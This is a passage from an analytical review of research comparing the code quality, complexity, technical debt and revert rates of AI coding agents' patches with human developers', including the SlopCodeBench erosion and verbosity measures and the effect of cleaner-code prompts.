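Small bug fixes leave little room for such differences, so features are a harder test. Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in five programming languages, where 58% of the extra edits were code. The share of unneeded code was still about the same for agents (20%) and developers (22%). But models that resolved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between the resolve rate and the share of needed code), while on SWE-bench Verified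 the two were practically unrelated. If this holds up, ranking agents by tests on large tasks could favour those that write more than the task needs, although this is only a correlation across 17 models.

The relative size of an agent's patches also depends on the benchmark. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) examines 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved. The model's patches were usually larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, though both contain feature tasks. Much of this difference probably comes from how the benchmarks were built. FeatBench includes only pull requests that neither add nor delete functions, so an agent that writes a new helper will tend to exceed the reference. In FeatureBench, comments and built-in documentation make up 33.8% of the reference lines, and an agent can pass the tests without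 writing them.

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuild a whole program from its documentation and a working copy that they can run but whose source they can't read. They tended to put everything in one file, very unlike the human-written versions. Complexity scores don't measure this difference, because moving a program's functions into one file changes neither their cyclomatic nor their cognitive complexity. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) therefore measures structure directly, by checking whether the agent's implementation and the reference implementation group the same pieces of code together. Low agreement shows that the two designs differ, but a person still has to judge which is better.

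### A study with a plan and no results yet

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a much larger paired comparison. It is a registered report, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. It contains no results, although its title sounds like a finding. Coppola and colleagues expect agents' fixes to carry more debt than human ones, but the paper is not evidence that they do.

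The researchers plan to draw on 628,000 past issues from 450 open-source projects. For each issue they select, they will restore the code to its state before the human fix and have an agent write its own fix without access to the project's history. They will run three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, in the same agent program. After each patch, they will scan the full codebase with tools including SonarQube and CodeScene, and they will run paired statistical tests on the results. This would avoid the mismatched starting points in Chen and Jiang's study.

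Coppola and colleagues' data-collection steps include a check that each patch is syntactically valid, but no step that runs the project's tests, so broken fixes could end up in the comparison. They also selected 110 maintainability measures. With a 5% threshold for significance, about five would appear to differ by chance even if agents and humans wrote equally good code. They say they will look for consistent trends instead of isolated differences, which should help.

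They also plan to estimate how debt would have grown if agents had made every fix, by adding up the differences in debt between the paired patches from release to release. This assumes each patch's debt is independent of the others. An agent working on its own earlier code might add more or less debt than this estimate.

### Is the developers' patch a fair standard?

Coppola and colleagues call the developer's patch a "pragmatic rather than absolute" standard. One reason to agree is that this patch has usually been through review, as in METR's study, while the agent's patch is a first attempt. A fair test of whether agents write worse code than people do would compare the agent's patch with a developer's first draft, which benchmarks don't include.

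*Refine After Generation* (2026) reports that SWE-agent's patches were 691% larger than the developers', counting all changed lines. Adding a step to trim the patches reduced the excess to 25%, and the agent resolved 24 more issues than without it. The trimmed patches also added fewer net lines than the developers' patches.

The model may also have seen the reference patch in training, as OpenAI found for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent that recalls the developers' fix will tie with them on every measure, but this doesn't show how well it would do on new code. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* found that 35% to 41% of the patches by agents that follow fixed steps matched the developers' almost exactly. The agents may have memorized these fixes, but many small bugs have one obvious fix, and the Django login issue even included its fix.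 Coppola and colleagues use only human fixes from before 2021 to be sure that no AI wrote them. The precaution is sensible, but a 2026 model has probably seen such old public code.

Merged code is not always good, either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the reference patches they reviewed, and Chen and Jiang concede that the developers' patches may not be optimal. If a developer's patch is worse than usual, an agent's patch can be better than it and still cause problems for the project.

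Using the reference patch to define good work can decide the result. In Goel and colleagues' test-based check, the share of code that was needed was 2.3 percentage points higher for agents than for developers. When they also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch, agents fell 4.5 points behind. The share of developers' code blocks that counted as unneeded dropped from 33% to 3%, which is unsurprising because their own patch helped to set the standard. Neither result is clearly right, because the first check penalises developers for useful behaviour that the tests miss.

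Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided some of these problems by creating the reference themselves. They took 400 short, working Python functions and introduced one or two small faults into each, such as an inverted condition. Undoing the fault fully repairs the function and never touches more than two lines. They measured how much more cognitive complexity a model's repair had than this minimal one, counting only repairs that passed the tests. For one fault that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other processing that no test required. When asked to keep as much of the original code as possible, models added 26.6% less complexity on average and passed slightly more tests. The models were fixing isolated functions, so the study provides little evidence about agents that have to find their way around a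 repository.

Zhu and colleagues also asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs and choose the one that was easier to review. In cases with a majority choice, the amount of changed code predicted it 95% of the time. Agreement between added cognitive complexity and the developers' choices was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a separate check of 100 repairs that changed far more than necessary, about 82% of those that could be judged contained pointless edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

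## Comparing agent and human code in real repositories

Unlike benchmark tasks, GitHub pull requests have no reference patch for comparison. An agent may be updating a library in one project while a person redesigns the database of another, so a gap between their scores may come from the tasks rather than from who did them. The advantage of real repositories is that maintainers merged the code and other people then had to work with it.

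### How researchers identify agent-written code

GitHub records which account submitted a change, but not whether an agent helped write it, so researchers look for traces that agents leave. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) first check the name of the branch that holds the change, because agents often start branch names with a prefix such as `cursor/` or `claude/`. They then check the login of the account that opened the pull request and the author name on its first commit. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they also search the description and comments for phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code". They treat a pull request with none of these traces as human-written, unless GitHub labels the account as a bot.

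When a trace exists, it is reliable. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, sampled 100 commits that they had attributed to AI tools in a similar way, and confirmed the attribution for all 99 that were still available. But this check can't find AI-written code that carries no trace. If a developer copies a function from a chat window and commits it under their own name, it is counted as human-written. Liu and colleagues left out a human-only baseline because they thought it would be too unreliable.

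Other researchers use the configuration files that developers commit for a tool to date when a project adopted it. Such a file shows that somebody in the project tried the tool, but not which lines the tool wrote or whether anybody was still using it a month later.

Many studies of agent pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset of nearly a million pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Their findings can agree simply because they are based on much of the same code.

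### What a raw gap leaves open

Agents tend to get easier work. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, sorted 9,428 agent pull requests by topic and found that developers mostly used agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. This difference alone can create a large gap in measured code quality. Suppose agents and people both introduce a code smell in 5% of simple changes and 20% of hard ones. If 90% of the agents' changes are simple and only half of the people's are, the agents' overall rate is 6.5% and the people's is 12.5%, even though they do equally well on each kind of change.

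Projects that adopt agents also differ from those that don't. To find similar projects for comparison, Agarwal and colleagues built a model that predicts, from a project's past activity, whether it is about to adopt an agent. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so it almost always ranked a real adopter above another project. If adopters are that easy to pick out, few other projects resemble them closely enough for a good comparison.

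People often repair agent code before it reaches a project's main branch. One developer quoted by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues wrote that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". Maintainers also reject many agent pull requests, so a study of merged code measures the combined work of the agent and its reviewers.

Finally, some of the "human" code is AI-assisted. If half of it were, and that half resembled agent code, a true gap of ten percentage points would be measured as five. Easy tasks and human repairs make agents look better than they are, whereas AI-assisted code in the human baseline shrinks the measured gap whichever group is better. Nobody knows the size of any of these biases well enough to correct for it.

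### Five agents against human contributors

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. The shares of merged pull requests below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median changed lines | Reverted within 90 days |
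|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Maintainers reverted (undid) Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's somewhat more often than human changes. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than the difference between agents and humans in general, and the revert rates support this.

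The comparison with humans is less reliable. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, which is a sensible way to control for differences between projects. But those projects contain only 9,750 agent pull requests, while the revert rate for Codex is based on 17,756. At least 8,000 of Codex's pull requests therefore come from projects outside the human baseline. Kraishan also counted a change as reverted if, within 90 days, a commit touched its most-edited file and had a message that read like a revert. That commit may have undone somebody else's work, so files that many people edit could have higher revert rates regardless of who wrote the original change.

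Strict reviewing is less likely to explain the Codex result, because maintainers merged a larger share of Codex's pull requests than of anyone else's. But developers may have discarded some of Codex's attempts before opening a pull request, and no public dataset would record that.

Kraishan measured the deepest nesting in the added code and the number of branching keywords per line, but not cognitive complexity itself, for the 8,933 pull requests with Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. The median was four levels of nesting for Claude Code and three for the other five groups, including humans. Which group wrote the code accounted for only about 1% of the variation in either measure, compared with about 10% of the variation in the share of comment lines. Claude Code's deeper nesting may also be due to the size of its changes, since a change of 495 lines is more likely to contain a deeply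 nested block than a change of 52.

Change size matters even more for Kraishan's finding that none of the agents creates more follow-up work per line than people do. The measure divides the number of later commits to the most-edited file by the number of lines in the original change. Claude Code had by far the lowest median, 0.5 commits per hundred lines against 5.3 for humans. But its typical change is also about ten times as long, which is enough to account for almost the whole gap. Its raw number of later commits was also below the human level, but by a negligible amount.

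Suspicious security patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was again the exception, at 9.5%.

### Equal numbers from the same projects

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues controlled for project more carefully. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones, all from Python projects. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods, then randomly dropped pull requests from the larger group in each period until both groups were the same size. The two samples therefore come from the same projects at roughly the same times, but the individual agent and human pull requests are not matched by task.

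They report on the "complexity" of the pull requests, meaning the number of commits, contributors, files, comments and changed lines, and the time until merging. None of these measures how complex the code is. All six differences between agents and humans, measured by Cliff's delta, fell between −0.146 and 0.137, and values closer to zero than 0.147 are conventionally considered negligible. Agents' changes merged slightly faster and attracted slightly more comments. The number of changed lines barely differed (−0.018).

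That near-zero figure is an average across agents that behave differently. Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than the people they were compared with (0.287 and 0.269), while Copilot and Codex changed fewer (−0.174 and −0.101). With a different mix of agents, the pooled result could have been on either side of zero.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also looked for changes that introduced bugs. They collected later commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", and traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that had last changed them. The share of pull requests with such a bug was lower for agents in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and negligible even there. The method misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and it can count typo corrections as bug fixes. Still, the agents' code looks no more prone to bugs than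 the human code, at least after review and on the tasks that people gave to agents.

### Warnings in merged bug fixes

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. SonarQube estimated that the added debt would take about 145 hours to repair, or seven minutes per bug fix.

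Cursor's 40 fixes introduced 331 issues, an average of more than eight each, but 233 of them came from one pull request. Without that pull request, the average drops to 2.5. The median is zero either way. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of changed lines, they found no statistically significant differences between the agents, though Cursor's median remained higher. They attribute most of the differences in raw counts to the size of the changes. The sample had only 15 fixes from Claude Code, compared with 949 from Codex, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

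Functions over the limit for cognitive complexity were the second most common code smell, with 157 cases, after repeated text strings. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, so we can't tell whether 157 is a lot. Bugs often occur in complicated functions, and a fix usually adds a condition, so people's fixes might push functions over the limit just as often.

### Redundant code and polite reviewers

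A duplicate detector can catch a near-identical copy of a login helper, but it would probably miss a function that does the same job with different code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) expect AI models to produce the second kind of duplicate more often.

They therefore used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar numbers. For every function that a pull request added, they found the most similar function already in the project, leaving out functions that had only been moved or renamed. A pull request's redundancy score was the highest similarity found for any of its functions. Across 617 pull requests in one project, crewAI, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans.

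Huang and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity on a larger set of Python projects and found no such gap. The change scored zero in about 85% of the more than 22,000 changed files. It scored 10 or more in only 11 files, five changed by agents and six by people.

The redundancy result is open to doubt. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score high. Human averages as low as 0.153 also suggest that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. Part of the gap could therefore mean only that agents add functions more often. This might still be a failure to reuse code, but a different one from rewriting a function that already exists. The result also comes from a single project, crewAI, which Huang and colleagues chose because it had the most pull requests in AIDev.

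Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier over the review comments. Reviewers were mostly neutral towards both agents' and people's code, but showed less anger and disgust towards agents' code. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot, where plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. That may well happen, but their data can't establish it. The comments come from all the Python projects while the redundancy scores come from only one, and nobody checked whether reviewers missed the functions that scored high. Reviewers can also ask for a duplicate function to be removed without sounding angry.

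### Issues left behind in 6,299 repositories

Liu and colleagues' survey is far larger, covering 302,579 commits by five AI tools (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each. They ran static-analysis tools on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted an issue as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit changed. They found 484,366 introduced issues, of which 89.3% were code smells. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, and those commits averaged more than 17 each.

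AI tools also removed smells, slightly more than they added (439,817 against 432,748). The difference is only 1.6%, so the way smells were counted could determine its sign. Liu and colleagues counted a smell as fixed if it disappeared from anywhere in the file, but counted a new smell as introduced only if it was on a changed line, which favours the tools. They also left out commits that only deleted code, which works against the tools because those commits would have removed smells without adding any. For correctness and security, the tools introduced more issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 security issues introduced for every one fixed.

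Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace in their survey, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Issues more than nine months old had survived about as often as those less than three months old (22.8% and 21.3%), which suggests that developers who remove an issue mostly do so early. Earlier research found that smells in human-written code also linger, but without human commits measured in the same way, it is unclear whether 22.7% is high. Two of the researchers inspected a sample and found that about 14% of the reported issues were not real and about 15% of the judgements on survival were wrong.

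So the survey shows that AI tools leave many small issues in public projects, but it can't establish that people would have left fewer.

### Comparing projects before and after adoption

Another approach is to measure how a whole project changes after it starts using an agent. Most active projects grow anyway, so a before-and-after comparison isn't enough. Difference-in-differences uses similar projects that didn't adopt the tool to estimate that growth and subtract it.

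Suppose the functions in a project have a total cognitive complexity of 1,000 when it adopts an agent, and 1,500 six months later. A similar project without an agent goes from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The first project gained 500 points and the second gained 200, so the estimated effect of the agent is 300 points. The subtraction removes the effects of project traits that stay fixed, such as programming language, and of anything that affects all projects in the same month.

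The method doesn't remove the effects of other changes that happen when a team adopts the tool. If a team decides to build a large new feature and adopts an agent to help, complexity would have risen without the agent too. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted an agent. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before adoption.

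He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 repositories that had committed Cursor configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar repositories that had not. Most adopters were small, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars. Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, they fitted a model only to months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, and subtracted that prediction from what happened.

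Agarwal and colleagues used the same method to study agents that open their own pull requests. They split the adopters into 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool and 117 that already showed signs of using an AI code editor.

| Monthly measure for the whole project | He and colleagues: Cursor | Agarwal and colleagues: agent as first AI tool | Agarwal and colleagues: agent after an AI editor |
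|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not significant | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| SonarQube warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Duplicated share of lines | +7%, not significant | +8%, not significant | −1%, not significant |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Cognitive complexity here is the total for the whole codebase, so it rises as a project grows even if no function becomes harder to read. This helps explain a contrast that He and colleagues emphasise. Cursor adopters nearly quadrupled the lines they added in the first month, and the gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. A short burst of writing would raise total complexity until somebody removed the added code, even if that code were no worse than before.

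To separate size from quality, He and colleagues fitted a second model that controls for the size of the codebase, the lines added that month and the previous month's complexity or warnings. In this model Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. They conclude that warnings grew in step with the code, while the code written with Cursor was inherently more complex. Controlling for size does not by itself explain the drop from 42% to 9%, because He and colleagues also list lines of code among the controls in their first model, and the 9% excludes any complexity that had built up by the previous month. The 9% is the better evidence that the code itself changed.

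The second model also estimated the reverse effect, of complexity on later speed. He and colleagues write that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines it adds in the next month by 64.5%, but their published coefficient of −0.718, on a logarithmic scale, implies a drop of about 39%, which is still substantial. This is some of the most direct evidence that complexity slows a project down. However, lines added are a crude measure of progress, because a team will also add fewer lines if it spends a month simplifying its code or has finished what it set out to build.

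He et al. tested their main result in several ways. It was stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor were the cause. Nearly half of the adopters also showed signs of other AI tools, so the estimates compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

The estimates for agents in projects with an AI editor need more caution. Two months before the first agent pull request, complexity in these projects was already significantly higher than expected, so something other than the agent may have been raising it. Agarwal and colleagues describe the early differences as isolated but concerning. There were also only 73 comparison projects for these 117 projects.

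### Projects that give agents written instructions

Average effects may hide the difference between careful and careless teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the projects from Agarwal and colleagues' study, grouping them by the files each team had committed to its repository to guide AI tools. The simplest such file is a page of rules, such as always using named constants. More elaborate projects define specialised agents, or workflows in which several agents hand work to one another. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, the main comparison is between those with any such file and those with none.

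| Measure after adoption | No configuration files | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| SonarQube warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated share of lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

The projects with configuration files added more code but gained only half as much complexity. Writing a page of rules takes a team very little effort, so the finding would be very useful if the files caused the difference.

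The timing makes this doubtful. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in this group had committed their first file before the month they adopted an agent, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues labelled every project by what it contained at the end of the study. They argue, correctly, that teams which write rules because their code is deteriorating would make the files look less useful than they are. But a team that still cares enough about its code to write rules months later probably also reviews more strictly, and it may use a better model, which would make the files look more useful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues name both possibilities, say that their design can't rule them out, and call their results "hypothesis-generating".

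The gap may even be due to chance. On the analysis's log scale, the two complexity estimates are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If we treat them as independent, the difference of 0.187 has a standard error of about 0.14, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. This is only approximate because the two groups share comparison projects. The firmer result is that complexity rose significantly in both groups, so a rules file doesn't prevent the increase.

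### Totals, densities and the mix of agents

In the pull-request studies, agent and human code are much alike, while in the repository studies complexity rises by a third or more. These results are compatible, because a project that merges more changes accumulates more complexity even if each change is as good as before. Where an agent was the first AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%, enough to produce the increase. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity rose without extra code, so volume doesn't explain it, but the rise had started before the agent was introduced.

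Growth in total cognitive complexity is the most consistent finding. It appears for Cursor, for both of Agarwal and colleagues' groups, and with or without configuration files. These results are not fully independent, because all three papers use the same method and share three researchers (He, Agarwal and Vasilescu), and two of the papers analyse the same projects.

Results expressed per line or per function are much less stable because they depend on how much code is added, just as padding improves a patch's debt ratio. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) used difference-in-differences to study architectural smells in Java projects. These are design problems that span several parts of a program, such as two packages that depend on each other. Smells per line fell by 6.7% after adoption, but only because the code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells hardly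 changed (+1.1%, not significant).

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of 50 long-lived Java and Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026, with the last version taken after each project had started to use agents. Code smells and SonarQube's estimated debt, both divided by the number of functions, were significantly lower in the agent period, and complexity per function showed no consistent change. This is useful evidence against the idea that agents quickly ruin established projects. But dividing by the number of functions favors code split into many small functions, and there were no comparison projects without agents. The new code was also a small part of the whole, since the projects gained about 90,000 functions in the agent period and already had about a million in 2021.

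Reverts, the size of changes, comments and security patterns depend mostly on which agent wrote the code. Pooled figures for "agents" therefore reflect whichever agent is most common in the data, usually Codex. Codex wrote 65% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's study and 78% of the bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues examined.

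## How complexity builds up when agents extend their own code

Scoring one patch at a time can miss damage that builds up slowly. Suppose a function has a cyclomatic complexity of 9, and each of five patches adds two more branches to it. Few reviewers would object to two branches, but after the fifth patch the function's complexity is 19, nearly twice McCabe's limit of 10, and the next developer has to understand all of it.

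Most of the paired comparisons also start from code that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own early design decisions. The studies of real repositories follow code over time, but people review and repair that code along the way. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend their own code and nobody else changes it.

### Thirty-six programs, built in stages

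The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages that Orlanski and colleagues call checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a written specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the files it left behind, but has no memory of the earlier conversation.

One problem, `code_search`, is to build a command-line tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text and simple text patterns. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must match patterns in the structure of the code, the fourth must fix what it finds, and the fifth must also handle Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rework it for the second version and again for the fifth.

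The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as commands, inputs and outputs. They don't name any functions or files, because that would give away part of the design. The agent never sees the tests, which cover the behaviour in the specification, error handling, further cases and everything from earlier checkpoints. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if all the tests pass, so a mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later one fail. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also report an isolated rate, which leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints.

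Fifteen models received a prompt that asked for a program that "100% solves the specification" and added that this was all the agent needed to do. No model solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints and solved 28.1% in isolation. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

### Structural erosion

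Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. The calculation first gives each function a mass:

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ------------------------------------------
                    mass of all functions
```

The square root keeps length from dominating the result. Take a program with three functions:

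| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass | Above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | No |
| C | 4 | 36 | 4 × 6 = 24 | No |

The total mass is 249, of which function A has 200, so erosion is 200 / 249 = 0.80. Now suppose somebody splits A into four functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines. No function is above 10 any more, and erosion is 0. (Four functions of complexity 5 contain 16 decisions, while A had 19. A split that kept all 19 would give three functions of complexity 6 and one of 5, and erosion would still be 0.)

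Whether the code got better depends on where the cuts fell. If each new function does one of A's four jobs (reading a file, checking its contents, calculating a result and printing it), a developer can change the check without reading the rest. If somebody cut A every 25 lines and passed a dozen variables from each piece to the next, a reader has to follow the same logic through four places, although erosion is 0 in both cases.

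The cutoff can also exaggerate a small change. If function A instead had a complexity of 10 and 36 lines, its mass would be 60 and the program's erosion would be 0. Adding one `and` to one of its conditions would raise its complexity to 11, its mass to 66 and the program's erosion to 66 / 115 = 0.57. Averaging over many programs smooths out such jumps, but the score for a single small program is less reliable.

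### Verbosity

The other score measures code that a program could do without:

```
verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other lines
            -----------------------------------------------------
                           all lines of code
```

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once or a check for an empty list just before a loop that would do nothing with one anyway. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged or duplicated, with lines that are both counted once. If the rules flag 30 lines of a 100-line program and 20 lines are duplicates, including 10 that are also flagged, verbosity is 0.40.

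The verbosity and erosion scores can move separately. An agent that copies a short helper several times raises verbosity but may lower erosion, because the copies add mass in simple functions.

### What happened over the checkpoints

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program, and the complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.

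One run by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how this happens. The problem, `forge`, asks for a command-line tool that manages computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the program's `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a handwritten loop in which each of seven options has its own pair of almost identical branches, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. A high erosion score is fair for that function, since adding another option now takes two more branches, whereas the library would need one line.

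Verbosity grew because agents duplicated more code. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of lines flagged by the rules hardly changed (+0.3%).

### Agents against 473 human repositories

To judge whether these figures are high, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history and treated each sequence like an agent's run.

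| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The human averages use each repository's latest commit, and the human growth rates are medians. The last two rows cover only the human repositories with enough data, 196 for erosion and 378 for verbosity.

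Agent code is much more verbose on average, and only 18 of the 473 human repositories are more verbose than the average agent checkpoint. Code that people maintain also tends to get more verbose, though much more slowly. Verbosity rose in about two-thirds of the human projects (last row).

The comparison is limited because the agents wrote small new programs, while many of the human projects are large and old. Erosion is a share of total complexity, so a small command-line tool with one function that reads the options and picks a command will have a large share of its complexity in that function, while a library with thousands of short functions won't. It is somewhat reassuring that the human averages were similar for hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars (0.33) and projects with at least 10,000 (0.37). But stars are a poor stand-in for size or age, and a hobby project may still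 be much larger than a benchmark solution. Orlanski and colleagues did not give the same 36 problems to human developers, which would have been a more convincing test.

The growth rates are harder to compare than the levels, because a "step" means something different for agents and for humans. An agent's checkpoint adds a whole set of features, and early in a problem the agent changes nearly as many lines as the program has. A human step runs from one sampled commit to the next, which may be a single small fix in a young project or hundreds of commits over several years in an old one. The claim that agents erode code five times as fast is therefore less precise than it sounds. Growth per thousand lines added would be a fairer measure.

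The verbosity rules also favour human code. Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on verbose code they had observed and on common social media complaints, and they say the rules target waste that agents generate. Rules based on agents' bad habits will find more of those habits in agents' code, and the gap might have been narrower had the rules been based on human programmers' bad habits instead. This objection doesn't apply to the erosion measure, which uses no such rules.

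Among the human-written outliers, the machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it deliberately keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. SciPy, a mature and widely used scientific library, has an erosion of 0.44. Neither score shows that the project is badly made, so there is reason to be careful when interpreting similar scores for agents.

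Even so, I doubt these problems explain the whole gap in erosion, since a factor of two is large and the `forge` example is plainly bad code. But they do make the factor itself unreliable.

### Current models

The models in that comparison are no longer the newest. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, run by the company that helped to fund the benchmark, has results for several later ones:

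| Model and reasoning effort | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
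| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

At its highest listed effort, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human repository (0.16 against 0.19). Erosion has improved much less. Even the best of these models has more erosion than the human average of 0.34, though Fable 5.1's 0.47 is close to SciPy's 0.44. The share of strictly solved checkpoints has barely moved, with GPT-6 Astra solving only three more of the 196 than GPT 5.5.

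Higher reasoning effort was associated with cleaner code. For Opus 5.5, moving from medium to extra high effort cut erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and quadrupled the cost, but the agent solved slightly fewer checkpoints under strict scoring.

Verbosity scores also depend on the version of the scoring rules. An older copy of Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 0.27 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.30. The current one gives 0.32 and 0.43 for what appear to be the same runs, since the costs and software versions are identical. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 0.03 to 0.11. The current figure for GPT 5.5 matches the one Orlanski and colleagues published, so the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and the human average probably uses the same scoring rules for both.

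### Asking for cleaner code

If agents write bloated code because they are prompted only for working code, a better prompt might fix it. Orlanski and colleagues tried two such prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including very large functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt contains instructions to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then clean it up.

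| Model | Prompt | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
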